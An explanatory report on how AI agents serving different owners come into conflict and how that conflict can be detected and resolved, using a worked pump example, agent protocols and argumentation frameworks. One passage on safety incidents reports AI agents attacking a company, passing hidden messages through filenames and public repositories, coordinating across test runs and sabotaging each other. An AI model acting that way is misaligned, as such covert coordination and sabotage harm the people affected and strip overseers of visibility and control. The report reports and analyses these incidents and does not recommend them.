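# Representing and Resolving Disagreement Between Independent AI Systems

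## What it means for two AI systems to disagree

Two AI systems disagree when they reach conclusions that cannot both hold. If one person owns both systems, the conflict is usually easy to end, because the owner can pick one answer. It is much harder to end when the systems are AI agents that work for different people or companies. (An AI agent is a program, today mostly built around a language model, that plans and takes actions such as editing files, placing orders or switching equipment on or off.) Each agent may have evidence that the other lacks, and nobody has the authority to choose between their answers. The parties then have to notice the conflict, set out each side's reasons for others to inspect, and settle the matter by a test, a formula, a bargain, a fixed rule or a ruling.

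### Principals, independence and incompatibility

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents, adds that the agent is accountable to its principal. It calls a session "multi-principal" if at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and no principal has authority over another's agent. The agents in such a session are independent systems, meaning that separate parties build, instruct or operate them and no common supervisor can simply overrule one of them.

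Independence of this kind concerns authority and does not guarantee that the systems reason differently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) traces the differences between agents to their context (the text and data in front of them), their scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and the underlying model. Agents that match in these respects tend to behave alike. In one of the company's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave a new code branch the same name. If two firms rent the same model, their systems may therefore make the same mistake even though they are independent.

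A conclusion is either a claim that a system asserts or an action that it proposes or begins. Two claims are incompatible if they cannot both be true, and two actions are incompatible if nobody can carry out both. Whether actions are incompatible often depends on circumstances. For example, orders to two suppliers conflict if the budget covers only one. Actions can also conflict when neither system has a false belief. Qian and colleagues imagine two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents edit the same repository. Alice's agent patches a security bug in two login files while Bob's agent reorganises those files and a third to remove duplicated code. Both changes are sensible, but the merged code can look plausible and still not work.

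Disagreement between independent AI systems differs from two similar situations in which a single principal can settle the matter. In the first, a language model answers the same question differently on two occasions because it chooses its words partly at random. Its operator can ask ten times and keep the most common answer without consulting anyone else. In the second, several agents work for the same principal. Anthropic, for example, set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, had them review one another's findings, and gave a separate arbiter agent the final decision on whether each flaw was valid and new. Those agents could disagree, but Anthropic ran all of them and had chosen the arbiter. Qian and colleagues point out that when there are several principals, no single one can settle a disagreement this way. A resolution has to come from agreement between the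 principals, an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or an arbiter they all recognise.

### An invented case: the pump

In a hypothetical case, a utility runs a pump, and an insurer covers the damage if the pump fails. The utility's agent, A, puts the chance of failure within a day at 2% and concludes that the pump should keep running. The insurer's agent, B, puts the chance at 20% and concludes that the pump should stop. Stopping would cost the utility $40,000, while a failure would cost the insurer $1,000,000.

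The two principals have told their agents to minimise joint expected loss: the loss to both companies together, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Assume that a stopped pump cannot fail. Stopping then costs $40,000 for certain, while running costs *p* × $1,000,000 on average, where *p* is the chance of failure. The costs are equal when

*p* = 40,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.04.

Above 4% the pump should stop, and below 4% it should run.

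| | Chance of failure | Odds of failure | Expected loss if the pump runs | Loss if it stops | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (utility) | 2% | 1 to 49 | $20,000 | $40,000 | Run |
| Break-even point | 4% | 1 to 24 | $40,000 | $40,000 | Either |
| Agent B (insurer) | 20% | 1 to 4 | $200,000 | $40,000 | Stop |

Both agents apply the rule correctly, so they disagree only about *p*. The disagreement is this simple because of the instruction about joint loss. If each agent considered only its own principal's money, no measurement could make them agree. A would run the pump at any probability of failure, since the insurer pays for a failure, and B would stop it at any probability above zero.

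The conflict is between the agents' actions, since the pump cannot both run and stop. Two analysts with different evidence can reasonably estimate 2% and 20%. If B's estimate were 3%, the agents would still disagree about the pump, but they would have no conflict to resolve because both would let it run.

Odds are handier than probabilities for working out what new evidence does. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or *p* / (1 − *p*). A's 2% becomes 0.02 / 0.98, which is 1 to 49. A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a test result: how many times more probable the result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then reduces to a multiplication:

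new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an inspector hears a noise that is three times as probable in a pump about to fail as in a healthy one, and both agents accept that ratio. A's odds of failure rise from 1/49 to 3/49, a probability of about 5.8%. B's rise from 1/4 to 3/4, or about 43%. Both figures now exceed 4%, so the evidence has led the agents to agree on stopping the pump, even though they still disagree widely about how likely it is to fail. B's odds are still 12.25 times A's, because both agents multiplied their odds by the same number.

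The two agents also need different amounts of evidence to cross the break-even point. A crosses it after any result with a likelihood ratio above 49/24, which means a result more than about 2.04 times as probable in a failing pump as in a sound one. B crosses it only if the ratio is below 1/6, which means a result more than six times as probable in a sound pump as in a failing one.

### Where agents of different owners meet

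Organisations have begun to connect their agents through common message standards. One is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, two months later. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations and reports production use in several industries. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project in August 2026, says the supporters include direct competitors. Private users are also part of the trend. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) links it to the arrival of personal agents, from companies such as Meta, OpenAI and xAI, that are starting to deal with other people's agents.

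Most of these figures come from promoters, and they measure support for a standard rather than how often agents with different owners clash. The recorded incidents do not show this either. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face and used filenames inside a compromised package manager as a hidden message board. It also cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Agents do, then, find each other on systems that nobody set aside for the purpose, but in both incidents they came from a single laboratory, and the problem was that they cooperated. In a laboratory setting, copies of one Anthropic model with incompatible instructions have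 sabotaged each other's work.

The case for treating disagreement between AI systems as a practical problem rests largely on how organisations have set up their controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that each organisation's logs, identity checks and monitoring remain separate by default. No mediating authority vouches for the other organisation's agent. So when two connected agents disagree, neither principal can see the whole exchange, and they have no shared forum for resolving the dispute.

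### What A2A and MCP leave undefined

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare's guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card gives an agent's identity, what it can do and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A Message holds text, files or structured data, and an Artifact is what the task produced. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle, which means that agents can work together without having to share their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. This lets companies connect their agents without exposing trade secrets, but it gives B no right to see how A arrived at 2%.

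In the pump dispute, B could use A2A to send A a task to stop the pump. A could refuse by moving the task to the state "rejected", and could attach a message with its reasons. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the data format, defines this state as being for work that an agent has decided not to perform. Rejecting a task with reasons is the closest A2A comes to expressing a disagreement. Because "rejected" is a final state, any further message to that task returns an error. To continue the dispute, B has to open a new task, in which it can cite the old one by number.

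The messages have no field for a probability, the evidence behind it, an objection or an appeal. B can send its 20% as plain text, as structured data or in a free-form metadata field, but A's software has no standard way to recognise it as a challenge to A's own figure. The specification defines nine errors of its own, for problems such as missing tasks, unsupported formats and mismatched versions, but none for disputed content.

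Qian and colleagues, who are promoting their own protocol, go further and call A2A "single-principal by design". That label overstates the point, because the specification explicitly addresses independent agents from different vendors, and in Ghumare's example a planning agent hands work to a vendor's agent it has not dealt with before. But every A2A exchange does have a client that requests work and a server that performs it, and the format has no role for two peers that both claim the right to decide.

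Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, so it governs how an agent reads the pump's sensor and has little to do with how two agents argue about the reading. The project's list of changes for its 28 July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains nothing on conflict. The largest change makes the protocol stateless, so each request carries all the information needed to process it and the protocol no longer keeps a session between requests.

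*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) scored five agent protocols on six features that a group of agents would need to govern itself: membership, deliberation, voting, the preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail. Full support earned two points and partial support one, for a maximum of 12. A2A and MCP earned one point each, and no protocol earned more than two. None of the five supported voting, the preservation of dissent, or escalation to a human. The analysis used the November 2025 version of MCP, which earned its point for auditing partly because its sessions kept a connection's state. The July revision removed those sessions, so MCP may no longer deserve the point.

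One protocol in the comparison, IBM's ACP, received partial credit for deliberation because it had message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. Ghumare reports that ACP merged into A2A in August 2025. However, the A2A 1.0 data format has none of these message types.

Kang and Diponegoro rated what each specification defines, and any of these protocols can transport a vote or an objection as ordinary content, so it would be unfair to read these scores as faults. A2A also allows extensions with new data and rules, though as of June 2026 Kang and Diponegoro had found none for governance. They conclude that a layer is missing above the message protocols. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a system design that is compatible with this conclusion. The design uses A2A to carry negotiation and conflict resolution, but has to supply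 the content of both because the A2A specification does not.

### What shared infrastructure can supply

Shared infrastructure means the records, formats, tests, rules and referees that all the systems in a conflict can use and inspect. It can supply a common record, checkable evidence, an agreed vocabulary, a named procedure for resolving the conflict, and a means of enforcing the result.

A common record lets someone who was not present establish what each side claimed and what they decided. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) sets a useful standard, which is that an outsider should be able to reconstruct the decision even if the agent that started the exchange has since lost its working state. The paper calls a record "shared" if authorised participants can obtain and verify its entries, so the record need not be public. It is unsettled whether the parties need a special system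 for this. The paper presents the benefit as a hypothesis and acknowledges that signed messages, a common directory and durable local histories might work as well.

The evidence has to be checkable, because a record of unsupported assertions is of limited use. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists among its failure types "zero verification", in which agents accept what their peers assert or deny without checking it independently. If system B cites a sensor reading, system A should be able to fetch that reading from the sensor's own log.

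The need for an agreed vocabulary is easy to underrate. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) criticises A2A and MCP for standardising the format of messages but not their meaning, so two agents can exchange a correctly formatted request about "New York" without understanding the name in the same way. In the pump case, A and B may understand "fails" differently. If A counts only a complete breakdown and B also counts a drop in pressure, their estimates of 2% and 20% could both be right.

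Once agents know that they differ, they can follow a named procedure, and the choice of procedure depends on the kind of conflict. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, match inquiry to uncertain facts, deliberation to competing proposals and negotiation to conflicting interests. They also warn that a majority vote or an AI judge can produce an answer without showing which evidence supports it. The principals do better to choose the procedure before any conflict arises, because afterwards each can work out which procedure favours its own side.

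Agents differ most from the people they replace in how decisions are enforced. They enter a market, as Anthropic puts it, with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, so the system around them has to enforce decisions. In MPAC's stricter mode, for example, an agent must propose a change and wait for a coordinator to authorise it before acting. If a conflict stays unresolved past a time limit, the protocol freezes the disputed resource, blocking new changes to it. A freeze does little harm to a shared document. But if two agents disagree about whether a pump should run, freezing it leaves it either running or stopped, so one of them gets its way until the freeze ends.

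## Detecting a conflict and finding its cause

Two AI systems can be in conflict for some time before either detects it. If one announces that it will keep a pump running and the other announces that it will stop it, a program that compares the two plans finds the conflict immediately. Other conflicts appear only after both systems have acted. Once someone has found a conflict, they need to find out why the systems disagree, because a measurement can settle a dispute about facts but not one about how much risk to accept.

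### Conflicts visible on inspection and conflicts that appear in operation

*Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) lists five types of conflict between agents that run telecommunications networks. It is an individual Internet-Draft dated June 2026, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft is not a standard, and it expires on 12 December 2026.

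A hard contradiction is a pair of demands that no plan can satisfy, such as an order to keep a radio cell's throughput below 5 Mbps and another to keep it above 8. In a soft contradiction, meeting one demand makes the other harder to meet, but both may be possible, as with a minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost. Action and ordering conflicts arise when two agents change the same device and the result depends on which acts first. Impact-level conflicts involve different devices, as when one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage and a power-saving feature elsewhere cancels the gain. In the fifth type, an agent's goal conflicts with a constraint that nobody expressed as a goal, such as a setting an engineer entered by hand, so there is no other agent to negotiate with.

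These types describe how two actions conflict, not why the agents chose them. The pump dispute is a hard contradiction whether A and B disagree about the facts, risk or their orders.

Janz and colleagues think another division usually matters more for choosing a remedy. Some conflicts are visible to anyone who reads the agents' goals and plans, while others emerge only when the system tries to satisfy all the goals together. In their example, an operator raises the capacity of one network "slice", a share of the network that serves one kind of traffic. The radio controller reacts within a fraction of a second and takes capacity from a neighbouring slice. The program that admits new sessions already works to the higher quota, but the transport controller needs seconds or minutes to adjust its routes. Until it does, the neighbouring slice misses its delay target. Every program has done its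 job correctly, and reading the individual requests would not have revealed the fault, which lies in the timing. Checking plans before execution misses such cases, so the draft's layered remedy adds simulation beforehand and an assessment afterwards.

Janz and colleagues also hold that acting, not reasoning, exposes agents to conflict. On this view, incompatible pictures of the network matter only to the extent that they lead two agents to different actions. The pump case partly supports this, since estimates of 2% and 3% lead to the same action. But suppose A and B, who hold those estimates, both accept a test result that is 1.5 times as probable in a failing pump as in a sound one. A's odds rise from 1/49 to 1.5/49, or about 3.0%, and B's rise from 3/97 to 4.5/97, or about 4.4%. B would now stop the pump and A would not, although they agree about the new result. Any likelihood ratio between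 about 1.35 and 2.04 would split them this way.

So a harmless difference of belief can later become a conflict, and it is easier to deal with when there is no time pressure. Janz and colleagues note that agents can prevent conflicts if they know each other's plans while still analysing the situation, and that acting earlier takes less effort.

The claim fits worst where agents produce conclusions. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, re-analysed published studies in education and political science and found that switching the language model that labelled the data could change an estimated effect by more than 80%, and in some cases reversed its sign. The models only labelled text. Somebody will probably act on the studies eventually, but counting those later actions stretches the claim to cover every belief that anyone cares about, and then it no longer helps to decide which beliefs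 to compare. Divergent actions are therefore useful for identifying urgent disagreements but a poor guide to which ones are worth recording.

### Five causes

The classification below sorts conflicts by cause. It is a working tool, and one conflict can have several causes at once.

| Cause | Sign that reveals it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The gap closes when each agent receives the other's evidence | Exchange the evidence and check it |
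| Different inference | The gap remains although evidence and definitions are the same | Find the step where the agents part and test it |
| Different meaning or scope of terms | Each agent accepts the other's claim once both spell out their terms | Agree on definitions and restate both claims |
| Different tolerance for risk, or different values | The agents give the same probabilities and choose different actions | Negotiate, or have the principals set a common threshold |
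| Incompatible instructions | An agent's conclusion changes with its instructions while the evidence stays the same | Return the conflict to the principals |

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) divides conflicts differently, into instruction, information, ethics, value and preference conflicts. Three of these categories concern values and only one concerns facts. For agents with different owners, it is more useful to divide factual conflicts further, because missing evidence, faulty inference and mismatched terms each need a different remedy.

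A disagreement caused by different evidence is easy to mistake for one caused by different inferences. Yang and Wang compared models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult test questions, and found that models of comparable accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the items, and top performers on 16% to 38%. Every model read the same questions, so differences in the text they were given cannot explain the disagreement. But the models may have learned different things in training, and that knowledge works like private evidence. An agent that relies on it should have to name a source that the other agent can look up.

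Two agents can agree on the chance of failure but differ over how much risk to accept. Suppose both put the chance at 3%, but one stops the pump at 2% and the other at 4%, so only the first stops it. Sensor readings can't show which threshold is right, but other evidence might help, depending on where the thresholds come from. If stopping costs $40,000, the agent with the 2% threshold treats a failure as a loss of $2,000,000, while the other treats it as a loss of $1,000,000. If the extra million stands for a lawsuit that the first agent expects, the dispute is about a forecast, and evidence might settle it. If the first agent is simply more averse to large losses, the principals have to bargain.

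An agent may also have priorities that its principal never chose. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced twelve leading models to prioritise one value over another. The priorities differed systematically between model families. Some of the inconsistent behaviour came from ambiguities in the specifications, the developers' documents on how a model should behave. Some apparent conflicts of values may therefore be disagreements about what a rule means.

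Instructions are hard to compare because an agent may hold several and follow one for an accidental reason. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 scenarios with up to five mutually exclusive instructions and varied only how the instructions reached the agent. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the agent followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the set-up. When they were in separate messages, it followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. The experiments tested agents one at a time, but they suggest that two agents with identical instructions in a different order could end up in conflict, so a comparison has to cover each instruction's position as well as its wording.

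### Where human experts part ways

Arguments between people give some idea of where disagreements start. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI between 2018 and 2026. A group of language models extracted 1,943 conclusions from the transcripts and broke the reasoning behind each into five types of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. The models then compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments, looked for premises that contradicted each other, and marked a difference as a "root" if it did not depend on any other difference.

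Opponents rarely disagreed over current facts relative to how often they cited them. In the debate about whether AI threatens human survival, facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root differences, compared with 40.1% for causal claims and 25.7% for forecasts. In the debate about jobs, facts made up 7.5% of the root differences and forecasts 47.8%. Evaluations played a larger part only in the debate about AI and human relationships, where the sample was too small to rule out chance.

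One comparison in the study pairs Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. One root of their disagreement is whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Four other differences depend on that question, so arguing about them first would waste time.

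The pump dispute could easily have the same kind of cause. A and B might agree on every sensor reading and still forecast 2% and 20% because they model differently how vibration damages a bearing. Exchanging more readings would then do little to resolve the disagreement.

These figures can't be used to estimate how often AI agents will differ over facts, because they come from human speakers, many of whom never debated each other, and language models did most of the sorting. The study also found that speakers stated 90.9% of their factual premises but left 42.5% of their evaluations and 39.7% of their definitions unsaid. If agents' written reasons have similar gaps, transcripts will tend to hide differences in values and definitions. Whoever diagnoses a conflict should ask each agent for its threshold and its definitions.

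### Telling a real contradiction from an apparent one

Many conflicts turn out at this stage not to be direct contradictions. In the relationships debate, only 25.7% of the opposed pairs reached conclusions that one person could not hold at the same time. For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a language model sorted 402 conflicts between written sources by cause. It attributed 175 to differences of scope or definition, 103 to measurement conventions and 30 to timing. It classed only 94, fewer than a quarter, as direct contradictions.

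Better definitions help reduce disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students label the texts of 14 political science papers under identical rules. Disagreement among the models and among the students clustered on the same borderline texts. It shrank among the students and the more capable models once the researchers clarified a vague rulebook.

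*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) automates the comparison of terms. Its language, Lara, lets researchers or AI agents write a claim with its evidence, assumptions and known objections in a form a program can check. A finding that one method beats another becomes a statement with separate slots for the two systems, the measure and the experimental setting. The program treats "better" and "not better" as contrary only if all the slots match.

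He and Liu apply this to two pairs of findings about pruning, a way of shrinking a neural network by removing parts of it. The findings in the first pair compare the same two pruning methods by accuracy in the same setting, so the claims attack each other and the program marks both "contested". The findings in the second pair compare the same systems on the same measure, but one comes from a BERT model and the other from a Llama model, on different tests. The program registers neither a contradiction nor an agreement, and lets both claims stand. It leaves an open question that specifies the missing measurement, in effect a request for a bridging experiment that reports both systems in one setting.

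For the pump, the slots would include the kind of failure and the period. The period is easy to overlook. If a pump has a constant 2% chance of failing each day, its chance of failing within eleven days is

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20.

A's 2% and B's 20% would then be the same estimate if B had an eleven-day period in mind. The bridging request is to ask B for its one-day figure.

The check's accuracy depends on the labels, and the researchers have to judge whether these describe the experiments faithfully. If A writes "pump 7" and B writes "north pump" for the same machine, the program will miss a real conflict. If labels are too coarse, it will report false conflicts. He and Liu encoded their examples by hand, which demonstrates the logic of the check but gives little evidence of how well agents would label their own claims.

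### Changing one input at a time

Once the terms match, an experiment can separate the remaining causes. An experimenter varies one input to one agent, holds everything else fixed, and reruns the agent to see whether its conclusion changes.

In the pump case, it makes sense to compare thresholds and instructions first because that requires no new run. Both agents accept the 4% threshold and have orders to minimise joint loss, so the dispute is factual. Next, A should receive the evidence that only B has, say a vibration record, but not B's conclusion, which A might simply adopt. Suppose A's estimated odds of failure then rise sixfold, from 1/49 to 6/49, a probability of about 10.9%. B's odds were 12.25 times A's and are now only about twice as high, so the vibration record explains most of the gap. It also ends the conflict, since A's estimate is now above the threshold for stopping the pump.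 If A had read the record and stayed at 2%, the agents would be drawing different inferences from the same data. B should also receive A's evidence, which may include a maintenance report that would lower B's estimate.

Researchers use the same method on a single agent's reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with one that contradicts it, then reruns the agent from there to see whether the answer changes. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) replaces a false claim with a correction and freezes all the earlier steps so that random variation in them cannot affect the result.

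*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that it is hard to change exactly one thing in a prompt, because any edit also alters the vocabulary, syntax and word statistics that the model responds to. If an experimenter changes a patient's gender in a medical prompt, the effect on the output may not come from gender alone. A's operator therefore needs a baseline of several runs with the original text and several with a rewording that keeps the meaning and is about as large as the edit being tested. If A's estimate varies between 1% and 5% across those runs, a move from 2% to 4.5% after a change of evidence does little to show that the evidence caused it.

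A2A does not require agents to reveal their internal workings, so only A's owner can rerun A. B's owner has to trust the result unless the two companies agree on a neutral place to run the tests.

### Comparing the agents' written reasons

Another method of diagnosis takes less work because it uses the reasons the agents have already written down. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) sorts cases into four states according to whether the agents' reasoning is similar and whether their conclusions agree. Each state has a default response, but other rules can override it, for instance when the potential harm is high.

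The two researchers tried the scheme on content moderation, where a platform has to keep or remove a post. In the larger of their studies, *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), five copies of one model judged 1,000 items from a hate-speech dataset. Each copy had a prompt that stressed a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. An encoder turned each copy's reasons into a list of numbers, and each pair of lists was scored by cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. Reasoning counted as similar if the average score over all pairs was at least 0.72, and conclusions counted as the same if at least four of the five copies agreed. The table gives the results beside the default responses from the first paper.

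| State | Reasoning | Conclusion | Default response | Items | Human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Same | Accept automatically | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Same | Accept, and keep the different explanations | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Different | Send to a human | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Different | Seek more context | 635 | 0.73 |

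Human raters disagreed most about the items on which the copies reasoned alike but decided differently. The four states also identified the most disputed quarter of the items better than a measure based only on the copies' votes, with an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of 0.59 compared with 0.50.

One row of the table counts against the scheme. The items it would accept automatically divided human raters far more (0.59) than those on which the copies reached the same answer for different reasons (0.34). There were only 41 of them, but the earlier study of 600 items had the same pattern. Five copies of one model that repeat the same argument may amount to little more than one opinion. Different prompts may not make the copies differ much either. In preliminary tests for *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), prompts that imitated individual experts produced little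 variation, while models from different providers varied much more.

Convergent disagreement is also hard to interpret. Wawer and Chudziak treat it as a possible sign of a conflict of values. In their example, a post accuses unnamed people of having lost touch with reality and destroying "everything we built". The copies focused on harm and community norms chose to remove the post, while those focused on free expression and the law chose to keep it. This could be a conflict between protecting a group and protecting political speech. But the accused people are unidentified, so missing context could also explain the split, and the written reasons may be rationalisations that had little to do with the decisions. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

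A more basic weakness of the similarity score is that it responds to topic and wording more than to logic. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about grant funding score 0.96, and negating one of them raises the score to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes this insensitivity to negation as a general problem of text encoders, and its tests include MPNet, the encoder family that the moderation study used. "The vibration exceeds the safe limit" and "the vibration does not exceed the safe limit" could therefore pass as shared reasoning, although the agents contradict each other about a reading.

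In the pump case, this method would probably give the wrong advice. A and B would cite the same costs and the same break-even point, and their texts would differ mainly in one number. Because their reasoning would be similar but their conclusions opposite, the method would treat the case as a likely conflict of values and send it to a human, even though the agents could settle it by checking the pump again. An argument graph, which shows how claims support or attack each other, would let the agents compare their reasons premise by premise and find the disputed number.

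## Recording claims, evidence and risks in a shared form

Two agents can compare their reasons premise by premise only if both have written them down in the same form. A shared record, which both agents can inspect, holds each one's claims, evidence, reasoning and assessed risks, and the procedure they have agreed on for settling the conflict. Programs need fixed fields to find where the agents differ.

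### The fields of the record

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a record close to what A and B need. It is designed for companies with heating and cooling equipment, where AI agents propose labels for sensors and faults, and a human steward reviews the proposals. Each argument has its own entry giving the source it relies on, the versions of the model and prompt that produced it, a score, and its status after review. Another entry holds the decision and every edit the steward made, with a name and a reason. A shared session number connects the entries, so an auditor can retrieve the whole history with one query.

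In this design the history is append-only, so people can add to it but can't change or delete anything. The working version doesn't do this yet, because it overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time. It also runs on a database made by MongoDB, Akhtar's employer, though none of the listed fields depend on that product.

The schema has no fields for hazards or losses, and a dispute about a pump needs both. It helps to separate each agent's beliefs from the risks of each action. The case and the details below are invented.

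| Field | Agent A (utility) | Agent B (insurer) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The pump should run | The pump should stop |
| Scope | Pump 7, next 24 hours; "failure" means a complete breakdown | The same |
| Confidence | Ten runs gave estimates of 1% to 3% | Ten runs gave estimates of 15% to 25% |
| Evidence and provenance | Report on a sensor fault, written by the utility's technician three weeks ago | Vibration reading from 09:40 today, copied from the sensor's own log |
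| Inference steps | The sensor is faulty, so its reading says nothing about the pump | The vibration is dangerously high, so a bearing is probably wearing out |
| Assumptions | Nobody has repaired the sensor since the report | The sensor works |

| Field | If the pump runs | If the pump stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The pump breaks down | Customers lose their supply |
| Likelihood | 2% (A) or 20% (B) | Certain |
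| Severity | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Who bears the loss | The insurer | The utility |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a breakdown | The operator can restart the pump but can't recover the money |

Two more fields apply to the whole dispute, the deadline and the agreed procedure. The deadline is 14:00 today. Under the procedure, a technician tests the sensor. If there is no result by the deadline, the operator carries out the safe default, which is the action the principals chose in advance to limit harm while a conflict is unresolved.

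Likelihood and confidence are separate fields. Likelihood is the chance that the pump fails, while confidence is how firmly an agent holds that estimate. Here the two agents' ranges fall entirely on opposite sides of the 4% break-even point, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the conflict. If A's estimates had ranged from 1% to 6%, another run might have reversed its conclusion.

Provenance is the documented origin and handling of a piece of evidence. Akhtar and Freeman describe it using PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium data model that links entities (such as documents and readings) to the activities that produced or changed them and to the people or programs responsible. For B's reading, the chain would run from the sensor to its log, then to B's copy.

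The scope field needs both a definition and a reference to a glossary. In one of Akhtar and Freeman's examples, the abbreviation DISCH means the discharge side of a mixing box on one machine and a position after the coil on another. Their record therefore stores the version of the glossary that applied at the time, so that anyone who later corrects a meaning can find the decisions that relied on the old one.

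The assumptions are the most useful entries in this case. A assumes that the sensor is still broken, B assumes that it works, and neither has evidence from today. A reader who saw only the two estimates would not know that the dispute depends on whether the sensor works.

### Working out which arguments survive

Filling in the fields doesn't show which reasons still stand after the other side objects. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the standard way to calculate this. His abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The calculation doesn't use the arguments' content, so two agents that accept the same list of attacks must get the same result.

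Take three arguments:

- *a*: Stop the pump, because the vibration is dangerously high.
- *b*: The sensor is faulty, so its reading proves nothing.
- *c*: The sensor passed its self-test this morning.

Argument *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. The set {*c*} defends *a* because *c* attacks *b*, the only attacker of *a*.

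The grounded extension is the set of arguments that a cautious reader should accept. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, compute it in rounds. They start with the empty set, add every argument that the current set defends, and repeat until nothing changes. The first round adds *c*, which needs no defence because it has no attackers. The second adds *a*, which *c* defends. *b* is never added, because *c* attacks it and nothing attacks *c*. The grounded extension is therefore {*a*, *c*}, and the pump should stop.

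Now suppose A objects that a faulty sensor may also report a passed self-test. Then *b* attacks *c* as well as *a*, so every argument has an attacker. The empty set defends none of them, so the grounded extension stays empty and every argument is undecided.

A preferred extension is a conflict-free set that defends all its members and can't be enlarged without losing one of those properties. The revised example has two, {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}, which are the positions that A and B can each hold without contradicting themselves. For an unresolved dispute, it makes sense to record both the grounded and the preferred extensions, because the empty grounded extension shows that the arguments so far settle nothing, and the preferred extensions show which positions remain to choose between.

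One way to break such a deadlock is to let only the more credible of two contradictory items attack the other. Han and colleagues did this with passages retrieved from the web for fact-checking, using credibility scores from a model. But two contradictory passages with equal scores don't attack each other, so both can be accepted. The method also had few conflicts to resolve. When the system retrieved ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained all ten in 73.1% to 93.5% of cases, depending on the dataset.

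### Attacking a premise, a step or a conclusion

Knowing that *b* attacks *a* isn't enough to tell which part of *a* is wrong, so structured argumentation also represents the parts of each argument. In ASPIC+, a widely used framework for this, an argument is a chain of rules that leads from premises to a conclusion. Rules are either strict, meaning they have no exceptions, or defeasible, meaning they normally hold but can have exceptions. B's argument might start from the premise that the sensor shows 11 millimetres per second. B then uses a defeasible rule to infer that the pump is actually vibrating at that speed, and a strict rule to conclude that the vibration is above the limit of 7.

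The comparison of 11 with 7 is not open to attack, but A could attack the rest of this argument in three ways. It could undermine the premise by pointing out that the log shows 4. It could undercut the defeasible step by saying that the sensor is faulty, accepting that the display showed 11 but denying that this reveals anything about the pump. Or it could rebut the conclusion by producing a normal reading from a hand-held meter.

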